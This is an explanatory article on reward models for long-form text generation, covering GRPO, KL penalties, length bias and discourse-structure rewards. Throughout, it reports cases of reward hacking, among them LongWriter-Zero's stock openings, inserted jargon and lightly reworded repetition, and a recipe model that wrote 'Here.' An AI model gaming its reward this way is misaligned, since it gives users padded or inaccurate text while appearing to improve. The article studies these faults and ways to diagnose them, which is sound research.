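# Reward models for discourse structure and factual accuracy in long-form generation

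## Reward models, reinforcement learning and reward hacking

A reward model gives a text a score, and a language model can then learn to write texts that score higher. In long-form generation, a single score usually covers the whole text, which can run from several paragraphs to many thousands of words. One proposed improvement is to directly reward factual accuracy and discourse structure (how the parts of a text fit together). Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, called for "discourse-aware and factuality-sensitive" reward models after the model they had trained to write very long texts learned to raise its score in ways that didn't improve its writing.

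### Training against a reward

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and an update to the language model's parameters makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable. The cycle then repeats with new prompts. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. The reward model can be anything that returns a score, even a rule that counts words.

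As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an episode for a language model usually consists of a prompt and one complete answer, and the answer receives a single reward at the end. In classical reinforcement learning, a robot or game player may receive a reward at every step.

For writing, that reward often comes from human comparisons. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a preference reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

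P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then minimises the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. If the reward model scores the chosen essay 2 and the rejected one 1, it gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 0.27, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the model's parameters is larger. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and a single score has no absolute meaning. The loss also does not account for why the annotator preferred one essay, so if the longer essay usually wins, giving longer essays higher scores will lower the loss.

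Huang, He and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of scorer in *Long-form RewardBench*. A sequence classifier is a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal representation of the text into a number. A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, either a grade for one answer or a choice among several. An LLM judge is a generative scorer with no special training for the job, only a prompt specifying what to assess.

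*POLARIS* (2026) uses an LLM judge to train a model that writes long stories. It argues that trained reward models reduce writing quality to one number, need their own training, and can become outdated as the policy's writing drifts away from the texts they were trained on. The judge's more detailed rubric only partly addresses the first objection, because its marks are still combined into a single number before they reach the policy.

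### GRPO and the KL penalty

Several of the systems that train models on long texts use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. In a smaller example, if four essays on the same prompt score 57, 51, 49 and 43, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so their advantages are 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4.

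| Essay | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | +7 | +1.4 |
| B | 51 | +1 | +0.2 |
| C | 49 | −1 | −0.2 |
| D | 43 | −7 | −1.4 |

The update makes essay A much more probable and B slightly more probable, while making C slightly less probable and D much less. Scores of 97, 91, 89 and 83 would produce the same four advantages. So would scores of 50.07, 50.01, 49.99 and 49.93, so a scorer's small accidental preferences can become full-sized training signals. If all four essays score the same, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that the policy learns nothing from such a group, however many of its answers were wrong. Ties are a practical problem for generative scorers, which Huang and colleagues found often give different answers the same grade when marking them one at a time.

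GRPO also applies an answer's advantage to every token in it, so each token gets equal credit whatever it contributed (*FIPO*, 2026). Even if essay A is 3,000 words long, the tokens in its best and worst sentences all receive an advantage of +1.4.

Most training of this kind adds a cost for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model as a reference and maximise

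average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities for the next token differ. It is zero when they agree. Take a word to which the reference gives a probability of 1% and the policy, after some training, 20%. In the simplest form of the penalty that word costs β times the logarithm of 20, or about 3β, each time the policy writes it. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward.

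*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the KL penalty as effective against exploitation of the reward model but says it also restricts what the policy can learn. Both effects appear in *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026), in which Xu, Hao and colleagues trained models with GRPO to write multi-chapter reports. With one reward per document and no KL penalty, the run collapsed at around step 80. With the penalty, it did not collapse but levelled off at a quality score of about 3.3, while a run that rewarded each paragraph separately reached about 4.3. Training without the penalty does not always fail, though. Wu and colleagues set its coefficient, β, to zero for LongWriter-Zero, and the model's benchmark results improved over 150 steps.

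### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it in terms of a gap between r*, the quality that developers want but cannot observe, and a proxy reward that stands in for it. Hacking occurs when training shifts the policy towards texts that do well on the proxy but worse on r*. Everyday usage also includes cases where the proxy reward rises but quality stays the same.

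Early training usually shows little sign of reward hacking. Miao and colleagues report that reward and quality typically rise together at first, but quality later declines as continued training exploits the reward model's weaknesses. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the limits of the reward model's training data. Strong optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of text that were rare in those data, where the score depends on superficial signs of quality.

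Reward hacking can arise from chance variation and repeated reinforcement, without anything like an intention to cheat. In an invented example, a reward model is trained on pairs of school essays in which the better essay was usually longer and had a larger vocabulary. A policy then writes four essays on whether schools should start later in the morning. One of them repeats its introduction near the end in different words, adding "multifaceted" and "paradigm". It makes no argument that the other three lack, but it scores 57 against their 51, 49 and 43. The update makes all its tokens more probable, including those in the repetition. After a few hundred updates, every essay restates its introduction and calls its question multifaceted. The reward has risen throughout, but a teacher would give the essays the same marks as before.

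Real training runs show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues review work by Singhal and colleagues in which answers grew longer over successive rounds of training, padded with repetition, elaborate formatting and empty phrases. Length alone accounted for much of the apparent improvement.

### Why long texts invite it

A program can score a policy's answer to a mathematics problem by comparing it with the correct one, but an essay has no correct answer to compare against. Wu and colleagues say this is why rule-based rewards generally fail for open-ended writing. Xu and colleagues add that even a single paragraph has many acceptable versions, so a program cannot check intermediate steps against correct ones either. The score therefore has to come from a person's or a model's judgement of the text.

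Answers become harder to judge as they get longer. Human raters find complex answers hard to assess and, according to Wang and colleagues, may take length itself as a sign of thoroughness. To test automatic scorers, Huang and colleagues had a model answer 100 instructions at eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted one false statement per thousand tokens into one copy of each answer, and similar but true statements at the same places in another copy, to keep the two equally fluent. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o picked out the accurate copy less reliably as the answers grew, and did worst when the error was in the middle. A small classifier coped better with length but caught errors more often near the end of the text. A policy trained against that classifier would therefore lose less reward for a false statement near the beginning than for one near the end. The test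 covered only one scorer of each kind, and newer models may well miss fewer errors.

Even a careful reader's verdict would be hard to learn from if it came as one number. Xu and colleagues work this out for a document whose reward is the sum of its paragraphs' rewards. When the whole sum drives the update, the multiplier on paragraph t is

r_t + R_(−t)

where r_t is that paragraph's own reward and R_(−t) is the total of all the others. In a report with nine sound paragraphs and one full of invented statistics, the invented statistics become more probable along with everything else. The noise grows too. If the paragraphs' rewards vary independently, the variance of the total rises in proportion to the number of paragraphs, and if they rise and fall together it rises with the square of that number.

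Noise alone might explain the weakness of document-level rewards, so Xu and colleagues ran a comparison to separate its effect from that of misplaced credit. They scored each paragraph but trained on the document's total, with more samples to reduce the noise. A small model trained this way scored 34.16 out of 100 on a benchmark of research reports, compared with 33.42 when trained on one overall score per document and 35.61 when each paragraph was rewarded separately. The differences are modest, and Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied both the training rewards and the benchmark scores. Human annotators agreed with the ordering, giving the paragraph-level method a mean rank of 1.84 against 2.41 for document-level training.

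Some of R_(−t) is useful signal. A paragraph that poses a problem affects how well a later paragraph can solve it, and a purely local reward gives it no credit for that. Xu and colleagues' rubric scores each paragraph for coherence with the text before it, but cannot score its effect on later paragraphs. Their results also show a limit to how finely a document can usefully be split, since six segments worked best and eight or ten did worse overall than two.

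### Polish, structure and accuracy

Surface polish is a matter of grammar, word choice and the smoothness of individual sentences. Discourse structure concerns the relations between parts of a text, such as cause, contrast or elaboration, which linguists describe with schemes such as Rhetorical Structure Theory. Factual accuracy depends on the world outside the text, and a reader can establish it only by checking claims against evidence. The following passage has polish and structure:

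> The Suez Canal opened in 1914, after ten years of American construction. Because it joined the Atlantic to the Pacific, ships sailing from New York to San Francisco no longer had to go around South America, which made the voyage thousands of miles shorter. However, ships wider than the canal's locks could not use it.

The sentences are clean and follow a logical order, from a cause to its consequence and then to a limitation set against the benefit. But the passage is false throughout because it describes the Panama Canal and calls it the Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea and has no locks. Changing "Suez" to "Panama" makes the text accurate without affecting its grammar or organisation. Shuffling the corrected sentences would spoil the structure but leave each statement true, while a few misspellings would damage only the polish.

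Polish, clear structure and factual accuracy probably tend to go together in ordinary writing, since people who write carefully often check their facts too. This makes polish a convenient proxy for accuracy in a preference reward model, which can assess polish from the text alone but not truth. Training may break the link between them. Wang and colleagues observe that when a scorer rewards answers that merely look well reasoned, a confident fabrication scores higher than an admission of uncertainty. A large language model acting as judge would probably catch an error about Suez from memory. It would be much less likely to catch a wrong founding date for a small company or a wrong sample size for an obscure trial, and long reports contain many such claims.

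## Diagnosing what a long-form reward pays for

LongWriter-Zero is a well-documented example of a model trained with a long-form reward that reinforced the wrong things. Its developers described the exploits they saw during training, and another research group later examined the finished model's stories for similar faults.

### LongWriter-Zero's three rewards

Wu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on another 30 billion tokens, mostly from novels and other books, and then ran 150 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty. The prompts were writing requests from real chatbot users. Each output could be up to 14,000 tokens long, including a plan that the model wrote before its answer. Each output received separate rewards for length, writing quality and format.

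For the length reward, another language model read the prompt and predicted a suitable range of word counts, from L_lower to L_upper. A text of n words then scored

- n / L_lower if it was shorter than the range,
- 1 if it fell within the range,
- (L_max − n) / (L_max − L_upper) if it was longer,

where L_max is the length at which the reward falls to zero. A request for a 3,000-word essay gives a range of 2,700 to 3,300 words. A 1,350-word essay therefore scores 0.5, and padding it to 2,700 words doubles this reward, whatever the extra words say. The formula can also make it cheaper to write too much than too little. If L_max were 12,000 words, a 2,000-word essay would score 0.74 and a 4,000-word essay 0.92.

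The writing reward was a preference reward model built on the larger Qwen2.5-72B. Wu and colleagues intended it to capture fluency, coherence and helpfulness, and they say in a footnote that it does not cover fine-grained factuality. The format reward checked that each output had one planning section followed by one answer. It also penalised repetition, because a policy could otherwise reach the required length with nearly identical paragraphs.

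To stop the reward with the largest numerical scale from dominating, Wu and colleagues normalised each one within its group, computed a separate advantage for each, and averaged them:

A_final = (A_length + A_write + A_format) / 3

Averaging lets a gain on one reward make up for losses on the others. Suppose a padded essay has an advantage of +1.4 for length and −0.2 each for writing and format. Its final advantage is +0.33, so the update makes the padding more probable even though the essay is slightly below average on two of the three rewards.

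### High scores alongside three exploits

The trained model did very well on the benchmarks of its time. In WritingBench, a small critic model scores answers to 1,200 writing prompts from 1 to 10. Arena-Write, which Wu and colleagues built, uses Qwen2.5-72B to compare a model's answers to 100 prompts with those of six other models, and converts the wins and losses into an Elo rating.

| Model | WritingBench | Arena-Write Elo |
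|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-Zero | 8.69 | 1447 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.55 | 1343 |
| LongWriter-Zero without the extra pretraining | 8.12 | 1221 |
| LongWriter-Zero without the extra pretraining or the planning section | 8.04 | 668 |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained to imitate example texts | 8.08 | 964 |

With GPT-4.1 as the judge, LongWriter-Zero beat each of six strong models on about 200 further prompts, with win rates between 62% and 98.2%. Three human annotators compared it with two of the six, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and also preferred it overall, though they judged more comparisons to be ties.

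During training, however, the policy also learned to exploit its rewards. It sometimes began with a stock phrase such as "Early morning...", because the writing reward reliably gave high scores to texts that opened this way. It also inserted sophisticated terms where the meaning did not call for them, because these also raised the writing reward. The first version of the paper gives "quantum entanglement" and "neural manifold" as examples.

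The length reward reinforced a different exploit, in which the policy repeated earlier passages with small changes. The format reward should have discouraged this, but its penalties were based on overlapping sentences and n-grams (runs of n consecutive words). Changing a few words in each sentence breaks up many of those runs while leaving the word count about the same.

A reward model can learn to favor jargon from a slight imbalance in its training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a widely used preference dataset. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. On test pairs that differed mainly in their use of jargon, reward models trained on the dataset disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

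The model scored highly on benchmarks despite such exploits, probably in part because it had also improved in other ways. A well-planned report with a few pointless technical terms can still be better than its rivals. The automatic judges may also have shared some of the reward's weaknesses. Arena-Write's judge was the same model that Wu and colleagues had used to build the writing reward, and they warn that WritingBench's small critic may be vulnerable to tricks with words and sentences. This concern applies less to the GPT-4.1 and human comparisons.

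Output length also affects what a benchmark can detect. *POLARIS* tested LongWriter-Zero on 180 story prompts that asked for between 1,000 and 12,000 words. The model wrote about 10,000 words whatever the request, with a median of 10,990 when the prompt asked for 2,000 to 3,000. In a typical story, 58% of the non-empty lines were exact copies of earlier ones. On a repetition measure where higher is worse, the model scored 0.694 on these stories but only 0.107 on WritingBench, where its answers were much shorter. A benchmark that mostly elicits texts of around 3,000 words would therefore miss most of the repetition.

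A GPT-5.4 judge using the *POLARIS* story rubric, which subtracts penalties from marks for quality, gave LongWriter-Zero an average of −27.1. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer and much smaller model without special training for stories, received +18.5. The largest penalties were for drift and bloat, and for repeatedly explaining or paraphrasing the same thing. *POLARIS* cautions that its short-fiction prompts differ from those LongWriter-Zero trained on. That difference may help explain why LongWriter-Zero produced exact duplicates, which an n-gram penalty should catch.

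LongWriter-Zero no longer leads on WritingBench either. *Writer-R1* (2026) reports that its own 8-billion-parameter model scores 0.871 out of 1, compared with 0.802 for LongWriter-Zero.

Wu and colleagues proposed discourse-aware and factuality-sensitive reward models as a remedy but did not build or test them. In the first version of their paper, they called only for "discourse-level-aware" reward models and described only the repetition and the keywords. They added factuality and the stock openings in a later revision, where they also report that structural checks and a stronger repetition detector had substantially reduced the most common exploits without eliminating them.

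The proposal only partly addresses the observed exploits. A reward for discourse structure might penalise a passage that repeats an earlier one without adding to the argument, but a fact checker would not, because repeating a true claim doesn't make it false. The fact checker would penalise a misplaced technical term only if the term made the sentence false, and neither reward would obviously penalise "Early morning". None of the three exploits is a factual error, so the case for a factuality reward needs other evidence.

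### Removing length or checking content

Some of that evidence predates LongWriter-Zero. In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. They first taught Llama-2 70B to follow instructions by imitating human answers. The model then scored several of its own answers to each new prompt, and these scores determined the pairs for DPO. After DPO, the model followed instructions better, but its answers were 22% longer on biographies and 64% longer on a general set of instructions.

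The extra length added more false claims than true ones. Lin and colleagues then added pairs chosen for accuracy. For each factual prompt, they used a fact checker to measure the share of correct claims in each of four answers, then paired the most accurate answer with the least accurate. In the full method, they also changed the imitation stage by training the model on its own earlier answers to factual prompts instead of human answers, which might contain facts it had not learned.

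| Training | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Factual precision | Win rate against the model trained on instruction pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| Instruction pairs | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy pairs | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
| Both kinds of pair | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% | 51.7% |
| Full method | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |

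Adding a check on content recovered much of the lost accuracy without weakening instruction-following. But even the full method left more false claims in each biography than the model had made before any preference training. Its precision was higher because the number of true claims had risen more. The accuracy pairs also didn't shorten answers to the general instructions, which were as long as those from the model trained on instruction pairs alone.

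The opposite approach is to remove length from the reward. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used a preference dataset in which annotators chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. An ordinary reward model agreed with the annotators on 86.8% of those pairs, but on only 39.3% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer, which is worse than guessing.

ODIN gives the reward model two heads, small final layers that each produce a score. During training, the sum of the quality score r_Q and the length score r_L has to predict the annotators' choices. A further loss separates the two:

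|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The loss is lowest when r_L follows length perfectly and r_Q has no correlation with it. Another term keeps the two heads from relying on the same internal features. Chen and colleagues then discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone.

ODIN reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy on the test pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Chen and colleagues say the remedies tried in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) either made the reward model less accurate or left a substantial correlation with length. When eight students compared answers of similar length, they preferred those from policies trained with ODIN to those from policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

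However, ODIN still favored longer answers even though its scores had a correlation with length near zero. Its accuracy was 82.4% when annotators had chosen the longer answer and 45.4% when they had chosen the shorter one. By those figures, it picked the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for the annotators. The correlation can disappear across answers to many different prompts while the scorer still prefers the longer of two answers to the same prompt. That preference matters for GRPO, rather than the correlation across prompts, because GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt.

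ODIN and FLAME address different faults. Removing the reward for length, as ODIN does, weakens the incentive to pad, but a short false answer can still score as well as a short true one. A fact checker can distinguish them but does not penalize true padding. Removing a feature from the reward also requires knowing in advance which one to remove, so ODIN's length head would not help with "quantum entanglement".

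Corrections for length can also go too far. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses pairs of answers to test a correction based on length alone. On hard pairs, where the worse answer is more elaborate, the correction raised a reward model's accuracy from 42.0% to 72.0%. On easy pairs, where the better answer is more elaborate, it lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 46.3%, so the bias had largely reversed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a more sensible target, that length should not affect the scores of equally correct answers. A 3,000-word report may still deserve a higher score than a 300-word one if it contains more of what the reader needs.

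Some rewards favour short texts. POLARIS uses a rubric that subtracts marks for faults, and found that shorter stories got inflated scores because they had fewer sentences that could contain faults. It therefore multiplies the reward by the square root of n / n_target, the story's length divided by the requested length, with a minimum of 0.15, so a story a quarter of the requested length keeps half its reward.

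### A diagnostic procedure

Since the bias can run in either direction and involve features nobody expected, it makes sense to begin by reading the outputs. Developers can compare the highest-scoring outputs from several stages of training with the untrained model's answers to the same prompts. A reader will notice patterns that nobody has thought to measure, such as every story starting in the early morning. POLARIS added a penalty for overwrought language to its rubric after its developers read purple prose from models trained on the rubric's positive criteria.

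Automated tools can suggest other features that a reward model may be wrongly rewarding. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, tested them by altering the answers, and combined the explanations that passed into six likely ways to hack the reward. These were more specific than labels such as "length" or "confidence".

The next step is to correlate the reward with features a program can count. For long texts, these should include the number of words, the share of duplicated lines and repeated n-grams, and the frequency of words that have become much more common since training began. ODIN's results suggest comparing answers to the same prompt, for example by subtracting the group's average from both the reward and the feature. If the reward has several terms, each needs its own correlations. Correlating only the total reward for LongWriter-Zero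 would not have shown that repetition raised the length reward and keywords raised the writing reward.

Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that correlation cannot separate the effects of features that occur together. Long essays, for example, contain more jargon simply because they contain more words. The researchers therefore changed one feature at a time, using a language model to rewrite answers to make them longer or add jargon, for instance. Rewriting also introduces small accidental changes. To cancel these out, they had the model rewrite each altered answer again to remove the added feature, then compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

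Edits need checking before anyone relies on them. *DynaCF* (2026) rejects an edited answer if it is empty, is identical to the original, or shares too few tokens with it. The overlap threshold is stricter for mathematics and code, where a small change can make a correct answer wrong.

Human judgements of the same pairs are also necessary, because a preference for some feature is not always a mistake. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually liked the lists too, and the models and people disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. The models' preference for longer versions was weaker, at 60.1%, but conflicted with human judgement more often. Across all five features tested, the presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. LLM judges were also biased, preferring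 flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The same method can test a long-form reward by scoring an ordinary essay against edited copies of it. One copy could have an added paragraph that paraphrases an earlier one, another could have a few impressive but unnecessary terms, and a third could have a stock opening. Dividing each change in score by the usual standard deviation within a GRPO group gives the edit's approximate effect on advantage. If the standard deviation is 5 points, an edit that adds 2 points raises the advantage by about 0.4, which is a strong incentive for adding three or four words.

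The test should also include edits that ought to lower the score, such as shuffling the paragraphs or replacing correct dates and figures with wrong ones. If the wrong figures barely change the score, training will do almost nothing to make the policy's figures more accurate.

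## Building a reward for discourse structure

A reward for discourse structure has to depend on how paragraphs relate to each other, so that shuffling an essay's paragraphs lowers its score. Researchers have based such rewards on the order of sentences in human texts, on a language model's grades for organisation, and on trees that show how each part of a text supports another. The trees come from Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which linguists developed in the 1980s to describe how texts hold together.

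### Rhetorical Structure Theory

To analyse a text with RST, a linguist first divides it into elementary discourse units, most of which are clauses. The linguist then joins neighbouring units into larger spans, and those into still larger ones, until a single tree covers the text. Stede, Taboada and Das (2017), in *Annotation Guidelines for Rhetorical Structure*, put the number of possible relations between two spans at about 25. In most of them, one span (the nucleus) makes the main point and the other (the satellite) supports it. The following passage has five units:

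> (1) Although a later start complicates the bus timetable, (2) schools should open at nine. (3) When lessons begin at eight, (4) many teenagers arrive short of sleep, (5) so they learn little before ten.

Four relations join these units into a tree, with the last row of the table at its root.

| Spans joined | Relation | Nucleus | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Concession | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | Circumstance | 4 | 3 |
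| 3–4 and 5 | Cause | 5 | 3–4 |
| 1–2 and 3–5 | Evidence | 1–2 | 3–5 |

If we follow the nuclei down from the root, we reach unit 2, the passage's central claim. The nucleus of the supporting span is unit 5. Together, the two units make a fair summary: schools should open at nine, because teenagers otherwise learn little before ten. Stede and colleagues suggest reading the nuclei this way to check an analysis.

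RST defines many relations by their effect on the reader. According to the RST site's *Relation Definitions*, a satellite is Evidence if understanding it makes the reader believe the nucleus more. A relation does not need a connective. Unit 4 would still be a cause of unit 5 without "so", and adding "therefore" between two unrelated claims would not make one support the other.

The definitions leave room for judgement. Someone who thinks the lack of sleep is the main point could make units 3–4 the nucleus and label unit 5 a Result. Stede and colleagues accept that readers can produce different but equally valid trees.

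A text can have a complete RST tree and still be incoherent. Every unit needs a place in the tree, and the RST site's list of relations includes Joint, which sets no conditions on the spans it connects, and Restatement, for a span that repeats its neighbour. An automatic parser can therefore build a complete tree from a padded or rambling essay. To be useful, a reward has to depend on which relations the tree contains and how they fit together.

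### Learning from sentence order

*Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation* (Bosselut et al., 2018), an early attempt, avoided parsing by using sentence order as a substitute for discourse structure. Its policy wrote cooking recipes from a title and a list of ingredients, and its reward came from a small neural network called a teacher.

The teacher learned from about 110,000 human-written recipes. It turned each recipe into a vector twice, once with the sentences in their original order and once with the order reversed, and training made the two vectors as different as possible. Each sentence entered as an unordered bag of words, so only the order of the sentences could distinguish the two versions. The reward for a generated recipe was then

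similarity to the human recipe − similarity to the human recipe in reverse

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If a generated recipe had a similarity of 0.8 to the human version and 0.3 to its reversal, the reward would be 0.5. Training compared this with the reward for the recipe that the policy produced by always choosing its most probable next word, much as GRPO compares an answer with its group's average.

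Bosselut and colleagues tried two forms of this reward. One scored the whole recipe and gave every word the same reward. The other scored overlapping windows of three to six sentences, and each word received only the reward for its own sentence. They evaluated the results with BLEU-4, which measures how many four-item sequences a generated text shares with the human one. The items were words, cooking actions such as baking, or the changes those actions cause, such as a rise in temperature.

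| Training | Words | Actions | Changes of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.74 | 4.83 | 26.35 |
| Reward for the whole recipe | 4.25 | 4.44 | 24.47 |
| Reward for each sentence | 4.88 | 5.60 | 29.14 |

The whole-recipe reward did worse than no reward, while the sentence-level reward helped most with actions and changes of state. Eight years later, Xu and colleagues found a similar advantage for local rewards with paragraphs of research reports.

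The human evaluation was less encouraging. Three judges compared the ordering of steps in each of 100 pairs of recipes. They preferred a policy that combined the sentence-order reward with a reward for word overlap to the imitation model, by 45.3% to 37.7%. But the combined policy had no clear advantage over one rewarded only for using the same individual words as the human recipe. Judges preferred the combined policy in 40.3% of comparisons and the word-only policy in 41.0%. Among longer recipes, the figures were 44.2% and 43.3%.

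The policy also exploited the teacher. Given the ingredients for chili grits, one version wrote a one-word recipe, "Here." When Bosselut and colleagues left out the comparison with the reversed recipe, the policy learned to write "Serve." and similar fragments. Restoring that comparison reduced the problem, as did continuing to train the policy to imitate human recipes while also training it on the reward.

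A subtler fault appeared in a recipe for strawberry pie. The ingredients included a pre-baked pie shell, but the policy generated instructions to fill it and bake it again. The teacher had learned that pies are usually baked after filling.

This design also needs a human text for every prompt. That is reasonable for recipes, where the dish largely determines the order of the steps. But an essay on school hours could begin with the evidence, the objections or the conclusion, so a reward for following one human essay's order would penalise good alternatives.

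### A judge and an authorship classifier

In *Align to Structure* (April 2025, revised February 2026), Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues developed two rewards that need no reference text. They trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, to write essays on about 26,000 prompts from sources including an English proficiency exam and the debating forum Change My View.

The first reward comes from an LLM judge, the much larger Qwen2-72B-Instruct. It gives each essay three whole-number scores from 0 to 5:

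- *flow*, for whether the ideas progress logically and are easy to follow,
- *organisation*, for whether the essay moves from general to specific and each section supports the main argument,
- *balance*, for whether important ideas get enough emphasis and the coverage is even.

The reward is the average of an essay's scores, so an essay with scores of 4, 2 and 3 receives 3. The judge's prompt also includes an instruction to mark down essays that are unfinished or contain nonsense words.

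Before training, Kim and colleagues compared the judge's scores with experts' grades for high-school essays. The correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.47, with coherence the highest and organisation at 0.44, which they considered strong enough to proceed. Squared, these correlations mean that each score accounted for only about 14% to 22% of the variation in the grades. Some disagreement is inevitable because graders also consider content and grammar, which a perfect judge of organisation would ignore. But school essays vary widely in quality, so the judge would probably agree less well with experts about one policy's answers to the same prompt, which tend to be more alike.

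The second reward uses RST. It builds on Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Threads of Subtlety*, who looked for structural differences between human and machine writing. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the essay into segments of about 400 to 512 tokens, because the parser cannot handle longer texts.
2. Parse each segment into an RST tree.
3. Count the discourse motifs, which are small recurring patterns of relations, and combine the counts from all the segments.
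4. Give the counts and the essay's text to a classifier, which estimates the probability that a person wrote it. That estimate is the reward.

A program counts motifs by first turning each tree into a graph. Every relation becomes a triangle whose corners are the two spans it joins and the larger span they form. In the passage about school hours, the Concession triangle connects unit 1, unit 2 and span 1–2. Span 1–2 is also a corner of the Evidence triangle, so the two triangles form a larger pattern in which the writer concedes an objection to a claim and then supports the claim. A motif can contain one, two or three triangles, with specific labels and directions.

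*Threads of Subtlety* identified 3,055 possible motifs and kept 207 of them. It selected them with a score called MF-IDF, adapted from a formula that search engines use to find a document's characteristic words:

MF-IDF = (the motif's share of all motifs in a text) × log((1 + N) / (1 + n))

where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the motif. Suppose a motif accounts for 5% of the motifs in one essay and appears in 99 of 999 essays. Its score is 0.05 × log(10), or about 0.12. If it appeared in all 999, the logarithm would be zero and so would the score. The 207 selected motifs had scores above a threshold of at least one standard deviation.

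This formula doesn't depend on who wrote a text. To find the motifs typical of people, *Threads of Subtlety* also compared each motif's average frequency in human and machine texts. In long stories, for example, people used more Joint relations, while language models used more Elaboration.

Kim and colleagues trained their classifier on human and machine texts from earlier datasets, additional human essays, and 5,000 essays by the untrained policy. They argue that people organise texts in richer and more varied ways than language models do, so rewarding human-like structure should make essays more coherent.

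They also reduced the reward for essays that were too short:

final reward = reward × (1 − α × shortfall)

where the shortfall is the missing fraction of the requested length. If α were 0.5, an essay of half the requested length would keep 75% of its reward. An essay that ran over lost nothing, so this term did not discourage padding beyond the target.

### Rewarding the tokens in a motif

Kim and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO. PPO trains a second network to predict, at each point in a text, how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is

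A_t = r_t + γV_(t+1) − V_t

where r_t is any reward that arrives at that token, V_t and V_(t+1) are the predictions before and after it, and γ is a discount on future reward. When the only score arrives at the end of a 1,000-token essay, r_t is zero for the first 999 tokens, apart from the KL penalty. Their advantages then depend entirely on the predictions, which become less reliable as texts get longer.

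With the classifier, Kim and colleagues therefore added an immediate reward for tokens that belong to motifs more typical of human writing:

r_t = 1 / (2 × number of tokens in the motif)

In their illustration, three tokens in a Circumstance motif receive 1/6 each and two in a Cause motif receive 1/4 each. The last token receives the classifier's estimate, which is 0.85 in this case. Because the motif rewards apply to particular clauses, the policy can make a well-supported concession more probable even if the rest of the essay is poor. In practice the reward covers many more tokens, since an elementary unit contains about 20 tokens on average.

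Each motif in the illustration adds half a point in total, while the classifier can add at most one point to the whole essay. If the rewards add up in the same way over a full essay, three rewarded motifs are worth more than the classifier's best possible score. The policy could then gain most by including as many of these motifs as possible, whether or not they help the argument.

During training with this reward, the proportion of human-typical motifs rose steadily and levelled off after about 50 batches, whereas under ordinary preference training it slowly declined. The policy clearly responded to the reward, but because training rewarded these motifs directly, their increase is not independent evidence that the essays got better.

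### How the trained models performed

Kim and colleagues had six models write 700-token essays on 1,000 test prompts and asked GPT-4o to compare the essays. One model was untrained, two were each trained on a different structural reward, two were trained on both structural rewards in succession, and one was trained on an ordinary preference reward model.

The models trained for structure beat the untrained and preference-trained ones, and the authorship classifier helped more than the judge. In the nine pairwise comparisons, the winner received 51% to 67% of the verdicts. With 1,000 prompts, chance alone can shift a percentage by about three points in either direction, so the closest results were practically ties. Adding the second structural reward improved results, but Kim and colleagues call the gain marginal given the extra computation.

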